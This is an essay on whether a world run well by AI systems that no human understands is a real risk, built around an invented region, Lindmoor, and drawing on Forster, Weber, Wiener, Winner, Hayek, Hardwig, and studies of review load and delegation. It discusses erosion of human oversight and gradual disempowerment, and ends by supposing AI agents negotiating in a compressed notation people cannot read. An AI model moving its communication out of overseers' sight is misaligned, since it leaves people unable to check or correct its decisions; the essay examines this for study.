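# Safe but incomprehensible: whether an AI-run world that humans do not understand is a real risk, and what understanding has to do with human agency

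## The scenario and the terms

One worry about artificial intelligence is a future in which AI systems make most of the decisions that shape people's lives, and make them well, but people can no longer understand them. This future involves neither of the harms that public debate about AI mostly focuses on, which are systems escaping human control and people using them against one another. E. M. Forster based a short story on a similar idea in 1909, and sociologists, mathematicians and political theorists have returned to it since. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how likely such a future is and whether anything would be wrong with it.

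### Lindmoor

Lindmoor is an invented region of two million people. For ten years AI systems have run its power grid, clinics and public budget, with better results than ever. The power supply is reliable, and taxes have fallen twice. People live longer than their parents did and wait days for operations that used to take months to arrange. Independent auditors count the outages, deaths and money, so nobody has to rely on the systems' own reports.

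Nobody in Lindmoor can say why the systems decide as they do. One spring, the budget closes a bus route that was full every morning and doubles the grant to a swimming pool. A clinic takes a woman off a drug but keeps giving it to her sister, who has the same diagnosis. The finance minister signs the budget and has the legal power to refuse it, but neither she nor the engineers who look after the servers can tell the passengers why the route was closed. Anyone may ask for an explanation, but the full one involves thousands of interacting considerations, and no one has managed to follow it to the end. There is also a short version that is easy to read, but people who read it still can't say what would have saved the route.

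Four conditions hold in Lindmoor together. Take away any one of them and a different problem remains.

1. AI systems make the decisions. If human officials made them, through rules and committees so tangled that nobody could trace a result to its reasons, Lindmoor would have an ordinary bureaucracy.
2. The outcomes are good. If patients died or the grid failed, the complaint would be about deaths and blackouts, and incomprehension would matter as an obstacle to stopping them.
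3. No human understands the decisions. If the engineers did, and kept it to themselves, residents would have reason to fear misuse, with a few people steering the budget where others could not see. If everybody did, Lindmoor would simply be a well-automated region.
4. Humans remain formally in charge. If the systems had shut the ministers out, this would be a takeover, however kindly the systems behaved afterwards.

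The condition about good outcomes separates Lindmoor from alignment, the usual subject of AI safety research. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Misalignment occurs when a system's behavior or objectives deviate from what humans intended. Neither definition mentions understanding, so the systems in Lindmoor could be perfectly aligned. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, has separate chains for incomprehension and lost agency. Five chains, from four speakers, run from alien minds that humans cannot recognize or predict to domination or harm. Two more, from two speakers, run from AI taking over human decisions to a loss of agency and power, which the speakers count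 as an existential threat in itself. These numbers are far too small to show how common either argument is. In Lindmoor, AI systems that humans cannot understand take over human decisions, but the domination or harm in the first argument does not follow.

The ministers may have less power than their formal authority suggests. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner wanted to ask "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?". *Reframing Technocracy*, an essay on the book from The Frailest Thing, quotes his reason that certain requirements might direct a technological society regardless of the character of the people who ostensibly hold power. Lindmoor's finance minister is in this position. She could refuse to sign, but her only reason would be that she preferred last year's budget.

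### Whether it will happen and whether it would be bad

How likely a place like Lindmoor is depends on technology, cost and the habits of institutions, so evidence can help answer that question. Whether anything would be wrong there is a question of value, which no discovery about what AI can do will settle. Someone could therefore think Lindmoor nearly certain and harmless, or think it will never exist but is still useful to consider, because assuming good outcomes lets us ask what else understanding is worth. However, if people who do not understand their systems are more likely to meet disaster eventually, Lindmoor's good outcomes would be a temporary run of luck rather than a stable state.

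One reason to take the scenario seriously is that systems more capable than people tend to be both successful and unpredictable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the position of people who can be confident that such a system will reach its goal but cannot foresee how. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's makers knew that it would try to win, but if they could have predicted its moves, they would have played as well as it did. Lindmoor requires more than this kind of uncertainty. A strong chess player can often work out afterwards why a surprising move was good, but people in Lindmoor cannot work out the system's reasons even afterwards.

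Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, thinks institutions are already starting to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. For Park, the danger is the "gradual normalization" of consequential decisions whose real logic is inaccessible to the people expected to govern them. Park is arguing for funding American mathematics and does not count such decisions, so the essay describes a plausible trend without measuring how far it has gone.

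### What the words mean

Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of something fit together, good enough to answer "why" and "what if" questions about it. Knowledge can require much less. The minister knows that the bus route closed, and the auditors' record gives her good reason to believe that closing it was right, yet she could not say whether a higher fare would have changed the decision. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) defines understanding similarly, as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, and adds that how much is enough depends on the person, the subject and the purpose. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. So the residents of Lindmoor can understand the grid without knowing it as well as an engineer does.

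An explanation is an account of why something happened, and it can satisfy a listener even when it is false. Verification means checking that a result is correct or meets a stated requirement, which a person can do without knowing why it is correct. Lindmoor's auditors do this all the time. They can confirm that every hospital had power throughout the winter without understanding the schedule that achieved it. Park makes the same distinction in mathematics, where "a proof is a product" and understanding is a capacity that people have to build through years of training.

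Something is incomprehensible only in relation to particular people, who do not understand it and could not with reasonable effort. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, Rosenberg (1980) argued that a system's incomprehensibility depends on the context in which people use it and the criteria by which they judge it, and is not a property of the system in the way color is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it daily and baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. Opacity is a looser notion. A system is opaque when its users or subjects cannot follow its workings. Secrecy is enough to make a system opaque, even though a secret formula might prove simple once its owner publishes it.

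Understanding an AI model is different from understanding its decisions or their long-term effects. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. An interpretability researcher in Lindmoor might trace which internal components were active when the system closed the bus route, and still not see why closing it made sense. A transport planner might see why without knowing anything about the model. Both might be unable to explain how ten years of such decisions have changed where people live and work. Zhu and colleagues, citing the philosopher Emily Sullivan, say that in science, people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without following every detail of the model's computation, provided that they grasp what the results mean and have evidence that the results describe the phenomenon. A complete account of the model's internals would therefore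 not be enough to solve Lindmoor's problem, and might not be necessary.

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims, act on them with some idea of the results, and correct course. Delegation means leaving a decision to another person or system. It may not reduce agency if the person who delegates can check the decision or take it back. Contestability means that people can, in practice, challenge the reasons for a decision and get it changed. The passengers in Lindmoor have a right of appeal, but they would have to guess the reasons for the decision they were appealing.

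Finally, "safe" means causing no catastrophe or other serious harm, and serving people's interests as they would judge them. The definition doesn't include being understood, because that would make a safe but incomprehensible world a contradiction in terms.

### Earlier versions of the worry

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells while a worldwide Machine feeds, houses and entertains them. The "master brains" who designed it have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbor's, and nobody understands "the monster as a whole". A Central Committee announces changes it did not cause. When the music develops a fault and the bath water begins to stink, people complain to the committee of the Mending Apparatus, then get used to the defects.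 Eventually the beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. In the end people die because nobody understands the Machine well enough to repair it. But the rebel Kuno objects earlier, while everything still works, that "The Machine develops — but not on our lines", and his objection would hold even if the Machine never stopped.

Max Weber, in *Science as a Vocation* (1917), was much less worried about everyday ignorance. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist doesn't know how the car moves and doesn't need to, because he can count on its behavior. Weber bet that the economists in his audience would each give a different answer if asked how money comes to buy things. He thought that people in societies without modern technology knew far more about their own tools. In his account, modern people are distinguished by their confidence that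 anyone who cared to find out how such things work could do so. They believe that no mysterious forces are at work and that calculation can, in principle, master everything. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. Lindmoor differs from the streetcar in this respect, because a passenger there cannot learn why her bus has gone, however much she wants to.

Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may understand a machine too late. He granted that they may in principle eventually comprehend any machine they build. But a machine that works faster than its operators can finish its task long before they understand how it did so, and by then their criticism no longer matters. He had seen checkers programs that learned from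 their own games and beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. He wrote that automation of this kind removes from designer and operator an "effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. An off switch is of little use to people who lack the information to know when to press it. Wiener also doubted that a servant could be both fully intelligent and fully subservient, and pointed to the Greek philosopher-slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

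Joseph Weizenbaum's concern was responsibility, rather than the accidents Wiener feared. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements back as questions, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which has a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs", Weizenbaum (1976) argued that anyone who relies on autonomous machines out of something better than despair or "blind faith" must explain to himself what they do and even how they do it. The University of St Andrews' lecture slides *What computers shouldn’t do* summarise his argument that computers should not handle matters such as law cases or battlefield planning, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible, in the sense that someone may know how Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move. Rosenberg,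 whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, quotes a 1972 article in which Weizenbaum had already drawn the political conclusion that nobody has a basis for challenging "what the machine says" when no human answers for it.

Winner's book widened the subject from computers to all of technological society. He distinguished manifest complexity, the web of specialized activities that is "no longer comprehensible to anyone", from concealed complexity, which arises when electronics take over work that people once did face to face or on paper and hide it inside a device. He considered two objections. The first was that ignorance is no problem and may even be liberating, because people can fly without understanding an airline and have more time for living as a result. Winner replied that this freedom is passive, since users have almost no influence over the design, operation or output of such systems. The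 second objection was that new intellectual tools, including artificial intelligence, would soon make the whole comprehensible again. Winner had looked for such tools and found none. General systems theory was meant to reunite the sciences but, by its own founder's account, had become one more specialty. This second reply has held up less well than the first, because the AI he surveyed was that of the 1970s. He also conceded that as long as the systems work without a major hitch, "complexity appears to pose no problem".

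Zhu and colleagues start from that concession. They ask what purpose understanding would still serve on a task that AI performs and checks more reliably without human help. They take up the question partly because mathematicians protested in 2026 at the flood of machine-made proofs. They answer that people need understanding to work out what they want, act effectively, govern together, and satisfy curiosity. Their paper is a design proposal illustrated with hypothetical cases, so it gives reasons for wanting understanding but no evidence that the people of a place like Lindmoor would miss it.

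### The main positions

Several of these views are compatible, and some people hold more than one.

- Understanding matters only as a means to safety and welfare, so if Lindmoor really is safe and its people live well, nothing there needs fixing.
- Lindmoor would be nothing new, since people have never understood more than a sliver of the world they depend on.
- Lindmoor will not come about, because AI good enough to run the region will also be good enough to explain it.
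- Lindmoor cannot stay safe, because people who do not understand a system will not notice in time that it has started to go wrong.
- People who cannot see what their choices lead to have lost part of their agency, even when every result suits them.
- A government owes its citizens reasons that they can examine and dispute, and good results do not discharge the debt.
- Understanding the world is part of a good human life, and worth having even when it serves no further end.

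## What people already rely on without understanding

A resident of Lindmoor who never asks about the budget lives much as most people do now. She takes tablets and crosses bridges without knowing why they work, and pays prices without knowing who set them. Weber thought this ignorance was harmless as long as anyone who wanted to could find out. Stronger versions of the claim that Lindmoor would be nothing new hold that people are often right to act on things nobody fully understands, and would be worse off if they refused.

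### Prices that nobody designed

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person holds. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. A planning board could collect such facts only as statistics, which lump together things whose differences in place and quality may be crucial to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide. But that man knows little about the rest of the world, so he also needs to learn how his plans fit with everyone else's. Hayek thought he could learn this from prices, and that prices work because they leave out almost all the detail.

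Hayek gives the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it, its price rises and its users economize without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer in turn, and the adjustment spreads until tens of thousands of people are using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compared these people to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He called the price mechanism a marvel and thought that people undervalued it because no human designed it and because those it guides "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". He also quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who held that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them.

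Hayek's argument about prices supports acting without knowing the causes of a change, but not handing over the choice of how to respond. It therefore doesn't show that people can accept an AI system's budget without understanding it, as they do with prices. Hayek was arguing against central planning, and Lindmoor's budget comes from something more like a planning board than a market. The tin user receives one number from outside and then makes his own decision about a business he knows well, while the bus passengers receive the decision itself. Hayek valued the price system partly because it lets individuals choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge in them.

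### Experts, and who stands behind them

Trust in experts is a closer parallel, because experts do hand people conclusions. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburetor, and asked whether such beliefs are irrational. He argued that a layperson's belief is rational if she has good reason to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry, even if she has not investigated the question and could not, cannot judge the expert's evidence, and perhaps cannot understand it. He also argued that she would usually be less rational if she insisted on making up her own mind, because her inquiry would be cruder than the expert's. A client who follows a lawyer's advice about a statute she has never read is in this position.

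Experts also rely on work they do not understand. Hardwig's main example is a physics experiment of the early 1980s on short-lived "charmed" particles, which produced a three-and-a-half-page article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different regions then went through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 events of interest to find the 47 that counted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig thought this meant either that a person can know something without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that the knowledge belongs to the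 community and not to any single member.

In Hardwig's argument, a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, the chain ends with many people who each have part of the evidence. In Lindmoor, the finance minister relies on the engineers and the engineers rely on the system, with no human after it in the chain.

A defender of Lindmoor could reply that the system is itself the expert at the end of the chain, since Hardwig defined expertise by sustained and systematic inquiry, which does not require the inquirer to be human. The defender could also point to the auditors, whose records give everyone good reason to trust the system. Both replies have some force. Mathematicians already trust in roughly this way when they accept a computer-checked proof that no person has followed. But a good record is evidence about the source,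 which Hardwig distinguished from evidence for what the source claims. He also noted that laypeople sometimes have good reason to reject an expert's word, because the expert may be biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Laypeople are badly placed to detect this. It matters less among experts, who can test one another's arguments instead of just accepting them, but in Lindmoor only another AI system could do that.

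### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century, although even specialists are still uncertain why it works. Doctors prescribe it because they have evidence that it helps.

Some ethicists defend opaque medical AI by pointing to cases like this. They grant that a structural engineer can explain each choice in a bridge's design, but only because engineers know the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors know the causes in their field poorly, and theories that sound convincing often fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. These ethicists argue that when theories are this unreliable,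 careful testing is a better reason to trust a treatment or diagnostic tool than an explanation of how it works. A hospital that chooses a less accurate tool because its doctors can understand it will miss diagnoses it could have made.

Critics reply with a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model had learned from hospital records, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records were accurate, but hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely wait would have put those patients in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that doctors could inspect and correct. Defenders of opaque tools answer that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing practice, and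 that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. This is true, but someone still has to notice that the question has changed, and that person needs to understand at least what the model's output means.

The literature has not settled the dispute. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. Even those who defend using unexplained tools want regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with standard care, and keep auditing it as conditions change.

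Lindmoor's clinics could perhaps meet those conditions, but its budget could not. Lithium is the same substance each time, and a trial can measure an outcome that everyone accepts as relevant, such as whether fewer patients relapse. Each year's budget happens only once, so no one can observe what would have happened if the bus had kept running. No trial can establish how much a swimming pool is worth compared with a bus route, either. The auditors can show that the region is doing well under its systems, but not whether closing the route helped.

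### How much people think they understand

People may also exaggerate how well they understand the world now, in which case Lindmoor would take less from them than they suppose. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this exaggeration the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts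 such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain the illusion.

Later researchers have found the effect in both children and experts, and for political policies and mental disorders as well as devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. They had expected power to strengthen the illusion, but power had only a small effect on it, though it made people more confident in general. Lindmoor's ministers may therefore be only slightly more prone to the illusion than its bus passengers.

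The size and meaning of the effect are less certain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants rated six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

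| Experiment | Items rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| 1 | Items they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 |
| 2 (327 people) | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| 2 | Items they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| 2 | All items, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| 3 (264 people) | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| 3 | Items they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 |
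| 3 | All items, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 |

Participants first rated themselves near the middle of the scale, so they were not claiming to be experts, and their average ratings fell by at most 0.54 points. Trying to explain a zipper also made people less sure that they understood helicopters, which suggests that failing at one explanation lowers people's confidence more widely. Explaining did not cause all of the drop, since people who copied text also lowered their ratings. In the third experiment, the drop for the explained item was only slightly larger than the drop after copying. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move toward the average on a second try, as another possible cause that earlier experiments had not tested directly.

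Part of the illusion may come from how the question is worded. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people who say they understand a zipper mean that they know what it does. They asked 83 students about a zipper and a hand-operated air pump, and told some of them from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical mechanism. For those students, the illusion shrank for the zipper and disappeared for the pump. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes the same point with a wireless speaker. Someone who asks how it works while trying to connect a phone wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Knowing what a thing is for and how to use it is a kind of understanding, and it lets people answer many of the "what if" questions they care about. The experiments therefore support the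 nothing-new argument less than they first appear to. They show that people know few mechanisms, but the passengers in Lindmoor would be content without the mechanism if they knew what would have saved their bus.

Scientists may share the illusion of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take this possibility seriously, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' understanding may be about as coarse as laypeople's, although science still works. Both groups may have this illusion because people do not clearly separate what they know from what others know. Wilson describes an experiment in which participants rated their own understanding of invented phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the knowledge was easy to get. If people feel that they understand something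 because they assume that somebody does, they could keep feeling that way after nobody does.

### What AI would add

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the training to read it, or the scale and form of the computation may prevent even a trained reader with full access from understanding it.

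Secrecy is an old source of opacity that disclosure cures. Another is lack of training, the situation of Hardwig's layperson, who can study or consult somebody who has. AI systems bring more of both, since companies guard their models and few people can read the code, but neither is new in kind or the trouble in Lindmoor. It is harder to say whether opacity that comes from the computation itself is new. Its scale is familiar from the price of tin and the 99 physicists, but its form is less familiar. Designers choose a neural network's architecture, and training then adjusts the weights on its connections until inputs lead to the right outputs. Different starting settings can produce different models from the same data, and a small change in a seemingly unrelated detail can shift what the model relies on. Burrell traced this opacity to a mismatch between optimization over very many variables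 and the way people reason.

People who think an AI-run world would be different usually say that today somebody understands each part of a system, and that this person can answer questions, shares concepts with other people, and has to live with the results. Markets and very large software systems are hard cases for all of these claims, since nobody designed markets and nobody understands the whole of a very large software system.

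The claim that somebody understands each part holds up fairly well. The owner of a flooded mine knows why she has no tin to sell, and the manufacturer who switched to aluminum knows why he did. Programmers wrote each piece of an airline's reservation system for some purpose, though Rosenberg observed that analysts who later try to modify the whole system find it baffling. Markets are also understandable in outline. Anyone can say that tin would become cheaper if a large new mine opened, but nobody in Lindmoor can explain the bus route even that well. Nobody understands how lithium acts in the brain, but the doctor who prescribes it understands her own decision and can give her reasons, whereas in Lindmoor nobody understands the decision itself.

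Being able to ask someone for an explanation does much less to set AI apart from other things people rely on. Nobody can ask the market why rents have risen, and the programmers who wrote an old banking system may be dead. People who can answer are not always reliable either. A doctor often adjusts treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses using associations she cannot spell out, and the reason she gives afterwards may not be the one that moved her. AI systems readily answer questions, but it is hard to know whether their answers are true. The same problem arises with human experts, though their peers can often check their answers.

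A more lasting difference between AI and the systems people already rely on is that people can explain those systems in concepts they share. Prices come from people wanting or needing things, and a journalist who traced a tin shortage to a flooded mine could explain it to any reader. Large programs are hard to read, but programmers divide them into named parts, each with a purpose. An engineer looking for a fault can reproduce it, change one input at a time, and read the few lines responsible without understanding the rest. No programmer chose the individual weights in a neural network for a reason, so an engineer can't explain a weight by working out what its author intended. How much this matters depends on how well researchers can translate what a network does into human terms, and on whether AI systems come to use concepts that no human could learn.

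The appeal to shared consequences fails in both hard cases. A trader can profit from a price that ruins a town she has never visited, and a software company usually suffers less from a crash than its customers do. A legislature could also make the company that runs Lindmoor's systems pay for the systems' mistakes. Having something to lose gives people a motive to be careful, but it does not make their decisions easier to understand.

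The nothing-new argument is therefore mostly right about individuals. A passenger who relies on Lindmoor's budget without understanding it is not much worse off than one who relies on particle physics. The argument is weaker for a whole society. Zhu and colleagues say that a community understands something collectively when its members understand different parts of it, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing so as people come and go. The 99 physicists met this standard, and a software company can meet it for as long as it keeps enough experienced engineers. Lindmoor has records, auditors and well-maintained servers, but no group of people who could put together the reasons for even one budget.

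Collective ignorance of this kind already exists about lithium, but it is confined to a small area with a lot of knowledge around it. Doctors know how much lithium is dangerous, which blood tests to order and what to prescribe instead. If Lindmoor's systems ran only the power grid, the region would be in a similar position, since its planners, doctors and officials would still understand their own work and could notice if the grid began to harm it. But the systems also run the clinics and the budget, which leaves much less of that surrounding knowledge.

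## How institutions could stop being understandable

Lindmoor's planners, doctors and officials once understood their own work. Several writers have described how institutions could lose that understanding through choices that each look sensible at the time. Together, their accounts suggest seven steps.

1. AI systems get good results, so people delegate more to them.
2. Organizations that wait for human review fall behind rivals that do not.
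3. Decisions outrun the people who review them.
4. AI systems deal with one another in forms that suit them better than people.
5. AI writes the records and summaries that people use to follow events.
6. Experts retire and nobody replaces them.
7. Taking decisions back becomes too costly.

The steps need not come in this order, and an institution could stop at any of them. By late 2026, researchers had measured growing delegation to AI and overloaded reviewers in real workplaces, and AI was writing part of the record in at least one. There is much weaker evidence that cautious institutions lose out to competitors, or that AI is the reason experts who leave are not replaced. AI systems dealing with each other in ways people cannot follow, and decisions that nobody can reverse, are still mostly forecasts.

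### Why people delegate

People can start delegating decisions to an AI simply because its advice is good. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a hypothetical chief executive whose AI adviser is right so often that her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". She sees the system achieve what she wanted but understands very little of how. This can happen without anyone deceiving her. Checking advice that is nearly always right takes time and rarely changes anything, so a sensible person checks less.

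*Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) names what she is accumulating. People take on intellectual debt when they accept answers that work without looking for the theories that would explain them. Medicine has long done this, and still does with lithium. Sometimes the explanation comes late: aspirin dates from 1897, but how it works was explained only in 1995. Zittrain proposed a collective balance sheet of the places where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers could start with the riskiest. People could still delegate, but the balance sheet would keep them from forgetting what they had delegated. The debt metaphor assumes that someone could eventually find the explanations, which may not be true in Lindmoor.

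People may delegate to AI even when they don't expect better results. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Yet only 22% of US respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work. Aiken et al. blame a system that rewards speed and volume.

Competition could push institutions to give up human oversight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict oversight to lose ground to those that don't, and expect states to face the same pressure from military and economic rivals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, likewise predicted that states which slowed down would quickly fall behind. Some employers already press their staff to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes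 Faster Than Humans Can Review*, note that Shopify has made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. These cases show that managers believe they need AI to compete, but they do not show that more careful firms fall behind.

A rule that binds every competitor can remove the disadvantage. No drug company gains by skipping clinical trials if the regulator refuses to approve untested drugs. States have no regulator above them, so they would need a treaty and some way to check that others were keeping it. Lindmoor's budget office has no rival, so it would delegate only because it was cheaper or worked better.

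### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that Lindmoor's systems make 240,000 decisions a day about benefits, permits and treatment, and that the region employs 50 people to review them. At ten minutes a case, each reviewer checks 48 cases in an eight-hour day, so all 50 check 2,400, or 1% of the total. The table shows what happens as the numbers change, assuming that 2% of decisions are wrong and that reviewers choose cases at random and recognize every error.

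| Decisions a day | Reviewers | Share checked | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 50 | 1% | 4,800 | 48 |
| 480,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 9,600 | 48 |
| 480,000 | 100 | 1% | 9,600 | 96 |
| 240,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 4,800 |

Random sampling is a good way to measure how often the system goes wrong. If reviewers find 48 errors in 2,400 cases, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is between 1.4% and 2.6%. If the total number of cases doubled and reviewers still checked 2,400, this margin would barely change, because it depends almost entirely on how many cases they check rather than on what share of the total they check. But the number of people who receive a wrong decision that nobody notices would rise from about 4,750 a day to about 9,550.

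Sampling is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If reviewers find no errors in a day's sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 800, which would mean 300 wrong decisions a day. A single catastrophic decision has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, and a 0.5% chance once the volume doubles. Reviewers could check the most dangerous cases first, but they would need a way to find them among the day's 240,000 decisions, and the obvious way is to ask an AI system.

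Reviewers can also count only the errors they recognize in ten minutes. They may miss a pattern that appears only across many cases. For example, a thousand refusals of repair grants might each be defensible but together drive residents out of a district. Even if 5,000 reviewers checked every decision, they might know only that each one met the standard, not why the system made it.

When a system applies a rule that people can read, they can study the rule instead of every case. Fifty officials could spend a month studying one tax rule and then understand millions of tax bills. Governments have always relied on this, and it would work for AI systems that used such rules. But Lindmoor's budget weighs thousands of considerations, so it has no short rule for anyone to study. The region could instead make fewer decisions, or make them more slowly, and give up some of the benefits.

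### Reviewers under pressure

Software companies already face this problem. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change takes effect. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

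The company coped mostly by handing review to AI as well.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Any review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

People still reviewed more pull requests in total than before, because there were so many more of them. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Approval without comment may only mean that the change was simple, although the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. When He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, so reviewers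 were not simply approving AI's work unexamined.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that such measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. But if quality did hold up, the company had little reason to bring back human review, and the process would continue in this way wherever AI works well. This was one company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending on AI tools, so others may be well behind it.

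In science, too, ideas may soon arrive faster than people can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A backlog of untested ideas would be less worrying than what happened at the software company, because they would not yet have changed anything.

Submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the later batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improved its tools and procedures. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)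 puts the October total at about 42,000. The cap restrains the most prolific authors but doesn't limit how many people can submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to the time that human moderators have. That is a fair description, and any institution that insists on human review has to accept a similar constraint.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers. In a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, 53.9% of survey respondents found AI reviews useful, but 49.4% said that the AI review overlooked points a human would probably have caught (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Using several AI reviewers may not fill such gaps, because *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that 20.9% of their criticisms overlapped, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. The same study found that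 most of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, and recommended adding AI reviewers to human panels instead of replacing the human reviewers.

### When AI systems deal with one another

People can at least read the code and papers in these examples. But AI systems might stop producing text that people can read when only other AI systems will use it. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might agree on a contract faster in a compressed notation than in English.

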